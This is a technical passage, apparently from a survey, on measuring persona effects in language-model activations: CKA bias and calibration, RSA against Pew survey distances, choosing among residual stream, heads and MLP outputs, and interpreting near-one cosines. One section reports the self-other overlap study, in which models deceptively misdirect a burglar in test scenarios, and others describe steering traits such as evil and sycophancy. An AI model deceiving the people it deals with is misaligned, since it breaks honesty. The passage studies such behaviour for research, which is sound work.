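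Kornblith and colleagues built in these invariances to compare separately trained networks. Such networks may learn the same features in a different order, so a useful measure has to ignore the order. Two personas, however, run on the same network with the same weights. Rotating the residual stream is harmless only if the weights that act on it change to match, as Elhage and colleagues note. A shift or rotation caused by a prompt therefore changes the input that every later layer receives.

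Not every shift is important, however. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that a shift at right angles to all of the next layer's weight vectors doesn't affect that layer's output. Such a shift still changes cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.

### Too few questions and too many dimensions

CKA also gives two unrelated tables a score well above zero when there are few questions and many dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) demonstrates this with random numbers. It compares a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that have 1,024 rows and from 10 to 250,000 columns. The score rises with the number of columns, even though the tables are unrelated.

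An approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote reduces to d / (d + n + 1) for two random tables that each have n rows and d columns. With 4,096 dimensions (d) and 100 questions (n), this gives 0.98. With 10,000 questions, it still gives 0.29.

Real activations have a lower chance level, because they vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of shuffling the questions in one of the tables:

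chance CKA = √(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two tables. The effective dimension is (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²), where λ is the variance along each principal component. It equals 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions. With 100 questions and an effective dimension of 20 for both personas, the chance level is 0.20. For the rectangle, the chance level is 1.47/3, or 0.49, so the rearranged persona's score of 0.47 is slightly below chance.

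Debiased CKA corrects for this inflation, which comes from the diagonal of the dot-product tables, where each question is paired with itself. It leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring accordingly. Its scores range from −1 to 1, and Shi and colleagues prove that they average exactly zero under shuffling. The rearranged persona scores −0.04. With 100 questions, chance scores are typically 0.014 in size. Debiased CKA ignores persona vectors, so the shifted persona still scores 1.

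Murphy and colleagues also tested real data, comparing layers of two image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same pictures. With ordinary CKA, shuffling the pictures barely lowered the scores for brain scans and did not lower the scores for magnetic recordings. The debiased version gave about zero for shuffled data and a small positive score for correctly matched scans. A persona study can run the same check by shuffling the questions under one persona.

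Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turned shuffling into a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the items 200 times, find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, and compute

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ),

with anything below zero set to zero. If τ is 0.98, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.5. Their tests on random data showed that RSA and Procrustes need the correction too. Neighbour overlap needs it much less, since its chance level is k / (n − 1) regardless of the number of dimensions.

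The correction weakened part of the evidence for a prominent claim by other researchers that image and language models represent the world more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, Gröger and colleagues found that the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that more capable models increasingly have the same items as neighbours, but that there is little evidence that the overall arrangement of items also becomes more similar.

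Shi and colleagues dispute the second half of that conclusion. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers and calibrated that maximum. The layers with the largest effective dimension tend to set the threshold for the maximum, but they may not be the layers that produced the highest score. In one family of language models, CKA rose with model size before the maximum was calibrated (a trend of 0.68) and fell with model size afterward (−0.85). When the layer was fixed in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend. Debiased CKA avoids the problem because its chance level is zero at every layer.

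For persona comparisons, the shuffling test is fairly easy to pass because it only checks whether the two arrangements are related at all. The same model reading the same questions under two system prompts will almost certainly pass. Testing whether a persona changes the arrangement more than a paraphrase does requires comparing paraphrases too. Gröger and colleagues add that free shuffling is invalid if the items come in groups, such as ten questions on each of ten topics. The shuffles then have to preserve the groups.

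### Outlying questions and small components

CKA doesn't change when every question shifts by the same amount, but it is very sensitive to a shift in only some of them. In the rectangle, if a persona moves only the sky question, from (6, 4) to (6, 24), CKA drops to 0.42, which is lower than for the rearrangement.

Davari and colleagues worked out the limit as the distance grows. Let ρ be the share of items in the smaller group, whether that is the group that moves or the group that stays. CKA then approaches

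ρ/(1 − ρ) × |m|² / s × √D,

where m is the mean of the smaller group before the move, s is the average squared length of all the items, and D is the effective dimension, all measured after centring. For the sky question the limit is 1/3 × 5/5 × √1.47, or 0.40. In a study with 100 questions and an effective dimension of 20, moving a single question of typical length far enough would bring CKA down to about 0.05. A persona that makes the model refuse one question and answer the other 99 as usual might push the score in this direction.

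They also showed the effect in an image classifier by taking its activations for 10,000 pictures and moving those for one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. In another experiment, they retrained a network to have high CKA between all its layers, and then to have low CKA. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% with high CKA and 85.4% with low CKA. They recommend using several measures and stating which kind of similarity each one captures.

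Earlier work had found the reverse failure, in which CKA stays high even though a table has lost important information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. They tested mainly on BERT, a 2018 language model.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe to classify sentences as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detected once a measure's score for it exceeded the score for two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. The probe was 80% accurate before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

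| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The ranking was different in a test of whether the measures ignored the random starting point, which compared two copies of a model trained from different starting points. Weighted CCA put layer 7 of one copy further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own copy. CKA matched the layers much better, and Procrustes distance fell between the two. Procrustes distance performed consistently well across a larger group of benchmarks, but on one set no measure beat chance.

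CKA's insensitivity in the first test follows from its formula. Step 3 multiplies dot products, so a direction with ten times the spread of another counts a hundred times as much in each table. If a persona changes the arrangement of questions only along directions with little variation, CKA can stay near 1 even though a linear probe easily detects the change.

### Comparing the arrangement of personas with outside data

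In the dissimilarity matrices described so far, each row is a question and each persona has its own matrix. RSA can also use a single matrix for the whole model, in which each row is a persona and each entry is the distance between two personas. Because this one matrix contains all the personas, researchers correlate it with distances from another source, such as surveys of real people. This version keeps the persona offsets that CKA over questions removes, because the distances between personas depend on them.

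Robbani built such a matrix for 169 demographic groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The distance between two groups in the model is one minus the cosine similarity of their activations at the last prompt token. The distance between the real groups comes from Pew surveys and is the average, over up to 300 questions, of the Wasserstein distance between their answers. That measure counts how much of one group's answers would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the other's. The final score is

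fidelity = Spearman correlation(model distances, survey distances),

computed over all pairs of groups of the same type, such as age combined with party.

With all groups pooled, the correlation in the residual stream peaked at about 0.17. But among pairs of a single type, it ranged from 0.07 for race combined with religion to about 0.50 for age with party and for education with income.

Centring here means subtracting the mean over all groups, which removes what the groups share and keeps their differences, whereas column centring over questions removes the persona vector. When Robbani subtracted the group mean, the pooled correlation rose from 0.185 to 0.301, but the correlation within each of the three types checked fell. Robbani attributed the pooled gain to differences in scale between types and decided against centring.

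The groups' names could produce a match by themselves, since "aged 18 to 29" is worded more like "aged 30 to 49" than like "Hindu". Robbani built a third matrix from a small text-embedding model that processed only the wording. Its correlation with the survey distances ranged from 0.21 to 0.64 depending on the type. When Robbani controlled for wording, one attention head that Robbani examined still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.59 in five of the six types.

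Geng and colleagues made a similar comparison for personality traits. Their human data come from a website where volunteers gave about 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". They treated two traits as similar for humans if the same characters scored high on both, and as similar for the model if their trait vectors correlated. Over all 73,920 pairs of traits, the human and model similarities had a correlation of 0.77.

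Each trait appears in 384 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and a standard significance test would exaggerate the evidence. Geng and colleagues instead shuffled the trait labels of one matrix many times, which gave correlations centered on zero with a standard deviation of only 0.004. The correlation between the original matrices was still 0.71 without near-synonyms, so they explained little of the match.

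The wording of the prompts made more difference. The main prompts named a character known for the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". On the 220 traits for which every version of the prompt worked, the correlation was 0.78 with these prompts and 0.64 with prompts that gave only the trait. Part of the match may therefore depend on what the model has learned about particular characters whom the volunteers had also rated.

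## Residual stream, attention output or MLP output

To use any of these measures, a researcher has to choose which of the several vectors in a transformer block to record. A persona can have almost no visible effect on one vector and a large effect on another, even at the same token and layer. The invented two-number stream for "blue", which enters the first block as (10, 2), illustrates this.

| Place | No prompt | Teacher | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
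|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2.83 |
| Residual stream after the addition | (11, 1) | (9, 3) | 0.97 | 2.83 |

The two attention outputs point in opposite directions, but the two streams are nearly parallel. If the stream had entered as (100, 20), the streams' cosine would be 0.9997, because most of each vector would come from the starting vector, which the persona doesn't affect. The Euclidean distance between the runs is the same for the attention outputs and the streams because both runs add their attention output to the same starting vector. In later blocks the starting vectors differ too, so the two distances can differ.

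Persona vectors avoid this kind of dilution, because the subtraction removes whatever the two conditions share. They also add up from block to block. With v( ) for the persona vector at a given place,

v(h′) = v(h) + v(attention output)

v(next h) = v(h′) + v(MLP output).

For a token that is the same in every run, the persona vector is zero at the embedding. The persona vector in the residual stream is therefore the sum of the persona vectors of all the attention and MLP outputs so far, some of which may cancel. If an attention output contributes (4, 0) and the MLP after it contributes (−3, 0), they add only (1, 0) together, so a researcher who measures only the attention output will overestimate the persona's effect on the next block's input.

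Attention and MLP outputs also differ in where their information comes from. An MLP can only transform persona information that is already in a token's residual stream, because only attention moves information between tokens. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the residual stream as running up through the layers for one token, and "attention streams" as running across tokens. For the 101st token in Llama 3 70B, they count 64,000 attention streams (8 per layer, in 80 layers, from each of 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers.

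### Normalisation and the output projection

The "input to layer 16" can refer to the residual stream before or after normalization, so two papers may use the phrase for different vectors. Models such as Llama normalize the residual stream before each attention or MLP calculation by rescaling it to a standard length and then multiplying each entry by its own learned weight. The rescaling removes differences in length, which affects Euclidean distance but not cosine similarity. The learned weights can change both. For example, weights of 0.1 and 1 reduce the cosine similarity between (11, 1) and (9, 3) from 0.97 to 0.86.

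The sums above hold only for vectors recorded before normalisation, which are the residual stream itself. The block computes with the normalised vector, which is what Izawa and colleagues record as the input to attention and MLP. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise each attention and MLP output before adding it to the stream, so "the attention output" could mean the vector before or after that step.

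An attention head's output can be compared as 128 numbers before the output projection or as 4,096 numbers after it. Before the projection, each head has its own coordinates, so comparing two different heads entry by entry is meaningless. One head's outputs under two personas can be compared there, but the projection can stretch some directions and shrink others. The two outputs may therefore look very different even when the projection removes most of that difference before it reaches the residual stream.

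### Demographic groups in Mistral-7B

Robbani compared the most places for reading activations, using the 169 demographic groups and the distances from Pew surveys. The groups fall into six types, each combining two attributes. The prompts described a respondent's identity but asked no opinion question. They followed four templates that Robbani wrote: a third-person statement, a first-person statement, a profile in list form, and a question with its answer. Within each template, the last token was the same for every group.

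At that token, Robbani recorded activations at all 1,089 places in the model, taking the head outputs before the output projection. Each place's score is the correlation between the distances between activations there and the survey distances. The places did not include each block's summed attention output, so the results compare the residual stream with single heads, not with attention as a whole.

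Comparing the best of 1,024 heads with the best of 33 layers would favour the heads, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a high score by luck. Robbani therefore chose each location using three templates and scored it on the fourth, repeating this until each template had been held out once. The first three columns of numbers come from this procedure in Mistral-7B, and the fourth from the same kind of held-out test in Qwen3-8B-Base. The last column gives the score of one Mistral head (layer 11, head 16) after Robbani controlled for similarity in the wording of the group names.

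| Attributes | Best head | Residual stream | Random projection | Best head, Qwen3-8B | Head 16, wording controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Education and income | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Religion and party | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Race and party | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Race and ideology | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
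| Race and religion | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The heads did clearly better in five types. For education and income the margin was only 0.03, which Robbani doesn't count as a win.

To test whether heads do better merely because their vectors are shorter, Robbani multiplied the residual stream by random matrices that reduce its 4,096 numbers to 128, the length of a head output, and put 1,024 of these random projections through the same selection. Their scores stayed close to those of the full stream, so vector length doesn't explain the heads' advantage. However, random projections preserve any large component that all groups share, and heads might do better because they contain less of it. Centring the residual stream lowered the score within each of the three types Robbani checked, which counts against this explanation.

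Robbani attributes this to dilution, in which a few heads arrange the groups much as the surveys do, but the other outputs in the sum obscure that arrangement. The scores for MLP outputs followed those of the residual stream, which fits this explanation.

Only particular heads are better places to read than the residual stream, and a researcher has to find them. Robbani also averaged the scores of all the heads in each quarter of the network. For religion and party, the highest of these averages was 0.23, while the best residual layer scored 0.26 when Robbani averaged the activations over templates. For the other five types, too, the average head scored lower than the best residual layer, even in its best quarter.

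The choice of template also had a large effect. For race and religion, averaging the activations over four templates raised the best residual score from 0.07 to 0.27, and the best head scored 0.16 under one template and 0.45 under another. Researchers who use a single template could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of where in the model they read the activations.

Head 16 in layer 11 correlated significantly with the survey distances in all six types, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.67 before the control for wording. Noise in the surveys and activations limits the correlation any head can reach, and Robbani estimated this ceiling at 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the type. The head's correlations were 39% to 74% of the ceiling. Robbani first noticed the head because it kept appearing among the top ten for individual types, so its selection was not entirely independent of the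 data.

The replication used Qwen3-8B-Base and two versions of it that other researchers had trained to simulate human behaviour. The best head scored higher than the best residual layer for all six types in all three models, although this comparison does not correct for there being more heads than layers. Race and religion was again the weakest type, and its result was not significant in any of the three models. Like Mistral, Qwen had one head that did well across types, but it was much later in the network (head 9 in layer 33 of 36).

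The case for using attention heads is weaker when the prompt asks a question, as it does in most persona studies. When Robbani added opinion questions to the Mistral prompts, the correlation with the surveys fell in five of the six types, from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party and from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income. It rose from 0.33 to 0.49 for race and religion. A head chosen on prompts that only state an identity may therefore be a poor choice for prompts that also ask a question. A good match with the surveys also doesn't make a head influential, since replacing the output of head 16 alone never produced a significant shift in the right direction.

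### Where persona vectors change direction

Izawa and colleagues looked for where a persona enters the residual stream. They studied six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser") in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each persona, they collected 200 replies by asking 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts, each pair having one prompt that induced the trait and one that was neutral. They averaged the activations over the reply tokens to get each persona vector.

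They computed this vector at four places in every block, the inputs and outputs of attention and of the MLP, and then took the cosine between the vectors from every pair of layers. At the inputs, which represent the residual stream, the persona vector's direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention block (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant to the end of the network.

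In earlier layers, by contrast, the persona vectors of neighbouring attention and MLP outputs pointed in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out. After the turn, the vectors from different outputs were mostly at right angles. Izawa and colleagues found this pattern for all six personas but not for ordinary text. Like other response averages, the vectors may still partly reflect wording.

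To find out which heads caused the turn, they gave every head a contribution score:

score of a head = (head's persona vector after the output projection) · (persona vector of the whole attention output)

The projected head outputs add up to the attention output, so a block's head scores add up to the squared length of the attention output's persona vector. Suppose that vector is (4, 0) and the block's two heads contribute (5, 1) and (−1, −1). Their scores are 20 and −4, which add up to 16. The second score is negative because that head's contribution points partly in the opposite direction to the persona vector.

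In each model, three heads had high scores for every persona: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. A dot product favours heads with long vectors, but ranking the heads by cosine similarity gave consistent results.

Izawa and colleagues also tested whether these places affect behaviour, since similar directions alone don't show that. They steered the model by adding 2.5 times the persona vector to one attention or MLP output at a time while it wrote replies under neutral system prompts. GPT-4.1 mini then scored how strongly the replies expressed the trait. The scores rose substantially only when they steered the attention blocks they had already identified, except that hallucination scores in Qwen also rose with steering at layer 19. Steering MLP outputs had little effect. The test partly depends on the geometry, because 2.5 times a longer vector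 is a larger change, and the persona vector may be longest at the block where the turn occurs.

Izawa and colleagues found further evidence by removing heads, which they did by setting the heads' outputs to zero, under prompts that induce a persona in Qwen. Trait scores fell sharply when they removed high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19, one after another. Removing random heads produced no such drop, and removing high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18 made little difference. Since the drop involved heads from three layers, it doesn't show that the three heads in layer 20 account for the persona on their own.

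They then compared steering at different places by the average trait score it could reach while the text stayed coherent, meaning at least 80 out of 100 on the judge's coherence scale. For the humorous persona in Qwen the results were:

| Place of steering | Trait score at acceptable coherence |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 |
| Attention output | 28.9 |
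| The selected heads | 60.7 |

Steering the selected heads worked best in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama, counting both adding and suppressing each trait. The exceptions in Llama were adding the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating traits, which worked better through the residual stream after attention. These results show where to intervene on a persona, which may not be the best place to measure it. But they agree with Robbani's finding that a few heads can carry a clearer persona signal than the residual stream.

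The persona vector's single change of direction may be specific to some models. In Gemma-3-12B, the vector changed direction sharply at several layers. Both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, had persona heads in several attention layers.

### The MLP output at the persona's own word

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) found that MLP outputs, which look uninformative in the results so far, play an important role at a different token. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B prompts such as "You are a good student" or "You are an Asian student", followed by multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The 16 identities differed in only one token.

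They chose ten pairs of identities. For each pair, they kept the questions that the model answered correctly under the first identity and incorrectly under the second, between 71 and 300 per pair. They then ran the second prompt, replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with the output from the first run, and measured

effect = change in the correct answer's logit − average change in the logits of all four answers.

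A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. The effect was consistently highest for MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11.

Replacing the first MLP's output only at the identity word ("good" or "Asian") had nearly the same effect as replacing it at every token. The effect of replacing an MLP's output at that word alone faded quickly after the first layer. Poonia and Jain also separated each layer's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later layers, and found that only MLPs near the end of the network had a direct effect. They conclude that early MLPs turn the identity word into a richer description, which the middle attention layers bring to the tokens where the model forms its answer.

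Tests on individual attention heads support the second half of this account. Several heads in layers 9 to 13 attended more to words for race than to other identity words. When Poonia and Jain replaced the early MLP output for "Asian" with the output for "good", those heads attended to the word much less.

Poonia and Jain's choice of questions could inflate the effects. The model had answered every question incorrectly under the second identity, so even an arbitrary disturbance had some chance of shifting it toward the correct answer. The good–sharp pair had a noticeably smaller effect in all three models. This would follow if the effect depends on the difference in meaning, but similar words also have more similar activations, so swapping them disturbs the model less. The larger Llama model showed mostly the same pattern. Qwen 2.5 1.5B also had large effects at its 18th MLP and first attention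 layer, which they do not explain.

Izawa and colleagues steered reply tokens, and Robbani read the last token of the prompt. At both positions, attention could already have brought in information from the persona text. Poonia and Jain found the early MLP effect at the persona word, before attention in the middle layers passes the information on. The three results are therefore compatible, because MLP outputs can matter a great deal at the persona's words and much less at the tokens that most persona comparisons use.

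### Attention outputs for prompts about self and other

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) uses the difference between attention outputs as a training target. It defines self-other overlap as how similar a model's activations are when it reasons about itself and about others in similar situations. The idea comes from neuroscience research linking empathy to such overlap in the brain. The paper's paired prompts differ only in who is involved. In one, "you" plan to steal an item and must suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model must suggest a room to Bob.

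The measure is the mean squared error between the two attention outputs at one layer, taken after the output projection. It equals the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of entries. Fine-tuning then adjusts attention's query and value weights to reduce this error.

Carauleanu and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by telling the model that a burglar named Bob wants the same expensive object as the model does, and having Bob ask which room the object is in. They counted it as deception if the model named the room with the cheap object. To check whether the overlap had spread, they also measured the error between activations on self and other prompts, averaged over all MLP layers.

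| Model | Layer trained on | Deceptive answers, before and after | MLP error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 73.6% → 17.3% | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 20 | 100% → 9.4% | 0.527 → 0.527 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 57 | 100% → 2.7% | 0.593 → 0.315 |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect, with deception rates of 73.2%, 100% and 100%.

In Gemma, deception nearly disappeared although the MLP error didn't change. Carauleanu and colleagues then averaged the error over all attention layers, and it had fallen from 11 to 7.67. Whether training increased the overlap in Gemma therefore depends on where it is measured. The attention result is the weaker evidence of a general change, because the researchers turned to it only after the MLP measure had shown no change, and because the average includes the layer that training targeted directly. The values 11 and 0.527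 are also on different scales. In Gemma 2, the output projection comes before the second normalisation, so the error of 11 isn't measured on the vectors that the model adds to its residual stream.

Another limitation of mean squared error as a measure of overlap is that it depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Halving the length of every attention output would cut the error to a quarter without making the two directions any more alike. Reporting the cosine as well would distinguish shorter vectors from more similar directions.

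The change in behaviour carried over to some new situations. In a treasure-hunt scenario, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but only to 99.7% in Mistral. The models could still tell Bob's point of view from their own. On a test of where Bob believes an object is, Mistral and Gemma scored 100% and CalmeRys scored 95.2%. All the scenarios were short and artificial. The training pairs may also have taught the models to give Bob the answer they would give themselves, which would reduce deception in these tests without making the models more honest in general.

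*Artificial Empathy* (2026), a later proposal for how AI systems could infer the goals of other agents, similarly criticises the method as mainly intuition-driven and points out that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent self and other. An attention output for a prompt about Bob also reflects Bob's name, the grammar of the sentence and the item he wants to steal.

*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to two roles of the same model and applied it to hidden states instead of attention outputs. In one role the model writes examples that follow or violate a stated principle. In the other it judges such examples without seeing the earlier context. Training for overlap between the roles improved accuracy on violating examples over ordinary fine-tuning by 5.1 percentage points in Qwen3-0.6B, 18.3 in Qwen3-1.7B and 3.7 in Llama-3-8B. Compared with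 matched training that weighted the examples the same way but left out the overlap term, the gains were 19.4, 0.3 and 3.4 points, so almost none of the improvement in Qwen3-1.7B came from the overlap.

### Choosing a place to read

The residual stream is the better choice for measuring how much a persona changes what the rest of the model receives, since every later block takes its input from there. It also suits monitoring for persona drift, which could come from any earlier component. Cosine similarity between raw streams is a poor summary for this purpose because of dilution, so a researcher should also report the Euclidean distance or the length of the persona vector.

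Attention outputs are more useful for finding where persona information reaches a token. They give one vector per layer, which avoids a search through a thousand heads. Later outputs may cancel an earlier one, so it's worth checking whether the change persists in the residual stream. MLP outputs are most useful at the persona's own words, or near the end of the network when studying direct effects on the answer.

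Single attention heads have given the clearest arrangement of personas and the most precise steering, but they require the most care because the useful heads differ between models, a search over many heads will turn up some high scores by chance, and Robbani's results changed when the prompt included a question. A researcher should choose the head on one set of prompts and test it on another, with the same kind of question as the final comparison.

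Recording head outputs before the projection lets the researcher choose among several of these options later. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 head outputs together contain 4,096 numbers, as many as the attention output. The researcher can compute the attention output from them by applying the output projection. Recovering the head outputs from a saved attention output would require inverting the projection matrix, which can magnify rounding errors.

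## How to read a similarity close to one

Raw cosine similarities between personas are often very high. In Vasilenko's experiment with agent documents, paraphrases of one document had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 at layer 24, and their average similarity to documents for other agents was 0.978. To interpret values this close to one, a researcher needs to know how far apart two vectors with that cosine are, and what the cosine would be if the persona made no difference.

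### From cosine to distance

For two vectors of the same length, the distance between them as a share of that length is

relative distance = √(2 × (1 − cosine)).

The formula comes from expanding the squared distance, |a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b). If both lengths are 1, the right-hand side is 2 − 2 × cosine.

| Cosine | Angle | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.8° | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 4.5% |
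| 0.99 | 8.1° | 14% |
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 20% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 32% |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 45% |

At a cosine of 0.99, two activations of equal length are still about a seventh of that length apart, so the figure doesn't mean they are 99% the same. The distance is proportional to the square root of one minus the cosine, so going from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes it ten times smaller.

*Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme case from Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had an average cosine of 0.9999. The first few entries of the final states for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. Averaging over tokens instead of using the final state lowered the average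 cosine to 0.453.

If two activations differ in length, their cosine understates the distance between them. Suppose the professor's activation is 20% longer than the teacher's and their cosine is 0.99. The distance between them is then 25% of the teacher's length, compared with 14% if the lengths were equal.

Very different patterns can also produce the same average cosine. An average of 0.99 over 100 questions could mean that the persona displaces the activation by 14% for every question. It could also mean that the activation stays the same for 90 questions and has a cosine of 0.90, a displacement of 45%, for the other ten. The second pattern might occur if a persona mattered only for questions about its own subject, so it's worth looking at the spread as well as the average.

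### The shared component

The dilution that hides opposite attention outputs in the residual stream also affects comparisons between whole activations. Suppose the stream had only two numbers, and the activation for "blue" were (10, 1) under the teacher prompt and (10, −1) under the professor prompt. Their mean is (10, 0), and each activation differs from it by 10% of the mean's length. The cosine between them is 99/101, or about 0.98. Centring them, here by subtracting their mean, gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

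The same calculation works for any number of dimensions. Let r be the length of each persona's deviation relative to the shared component, and let c be the cosine between the two deviations. If the deviations are at right angles to the shared component, then

raw cosine = (1 + r²c) / (1 + r²).

| Size of deviations (r) | Same direction (c = 1) | Right angles (c = 0) | Opposite (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
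| 0.1 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

With deviations of 10%, every possible relationship between the two personas produces a raw cosine between 0.98 and 1.

Centring brings out the deviations, but it creates a problem of its own. The −1 in the example isn't evidence that the teacher and the professor are opposites, because any two different vectors have a cosine of −1 after a researcher subtracts their mean. More generally, centring forces k vectors to add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is then also zero, and if each centred vector has length L, expanding it gives

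0 = kL² + k(k − 1)L² × (average pairwise cosine),

so the average pairwise cosine has to be −1/(k − 1). That is −0.5 for three personas and −0.05 for 20. For 275, the number of roles in the Assistant Axis study, it is only −0.004. If the lengths differ, the average can be somewhat different, but the vectors still have to cancel out.

The result for one pair also depends on which other personas are in the set. Suppose the researcher adds a pirate persona with an activation of (10, 9). The mean of all three is (10, 3), and the centred vectors are (0, −2) for the teacher, (0, −4) for the professor and (0, 6) for the pirate. The teacher and the professor now have a cosine of 1 instead of −1, although their activations haven't changed.

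A researcher with only a few personas can avoid both problems by subtracting a mean computed from other activations, such as those under a neutral prompt or a large, varied set of other personas. The centred cosine then measures how similar the two personas' activations are relative to that reference.

### Anisotropy

Activations have a large shared component even when no persona is involved. This is called anisotropy, and researchers usually measure it by the average cosine between activations for randomly chosen words, which would be zero if activations pointed equally in all directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that GPT-2's average cosine was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

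Ethayarajh showed that the same cosine can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a word's activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If the average for random pairs of words is 0, the surrounding sentence barely affects the word's activation. If that average is 0.99, the sentence has a large effect, because the word's activations in two different sentences are on average less similar than those of two random words.

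Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the random-word average for each layer. When that average is high, the result is small even for very similar personas. Suppose random words average 0.99 in one layer and 0.50 in another, and two personas have cosines of 0.995 and 0.75 in those layers. Subtraction gives 0.005 and 0.25, which makes the personas look far more alike in the second layer. The ratio (1 − cosine) / (1 − average cosine) is easier to compare across layers. It is 0.5 in both, because the personas' cosine is half as far from 1 as the random-word average is.

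A few dimensions can account for most of the anisotropy. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so each dimension's contribution can be calculated. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite* for the two most anisotropic layers in each of four models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Three of the 768 dimensions accounted for between 81% and 99.7% of the average cosine. In the last layer of one model, XLNet, a single dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. They call these rogue dimensions.

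A dimension with a large but constant value raises every cosine by a similar amount, and the other dimensions still determine which pairs score higher. A dimension whose value varies a lot also affects the ranking. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant dimensions and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining ones explained. In BERT's layer 11, the rest explained only 5% after one dimension was removed. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one was removed and 23% after three were.

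Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the models' predicted words changed. The dimensions that contributed most to the cosine similarity were not the ones that affected the predictions most, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. A high cosine similarity may therefore mostly reflect dimensions that have little effect on the output.

Rogue dimensions also varied with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. This is a concern for persona comparisons because a longer system prompt moves every word of the question to a later position. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and then divides by its standard deviation. Centring, which only subtracts the mean, leaves a rogue dimension's large variation in place. Standardisation removes that too, but it also gives dimensions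 that hardly vary the same weight as all the others.

### Why activations share a direction

An older explanation of anisotropy is that rare words cause it. During training, a model repeatedly lowers the probability of words that don't appear, which may push the vectors of rare words in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on models that read characters or bytes and so have few or no rare vocabulary items. They found anisotropy in these models too, as well as in transformers for speech and most transformers for images. They did not find it in most of the image networks based on convolution, an older design without attention.

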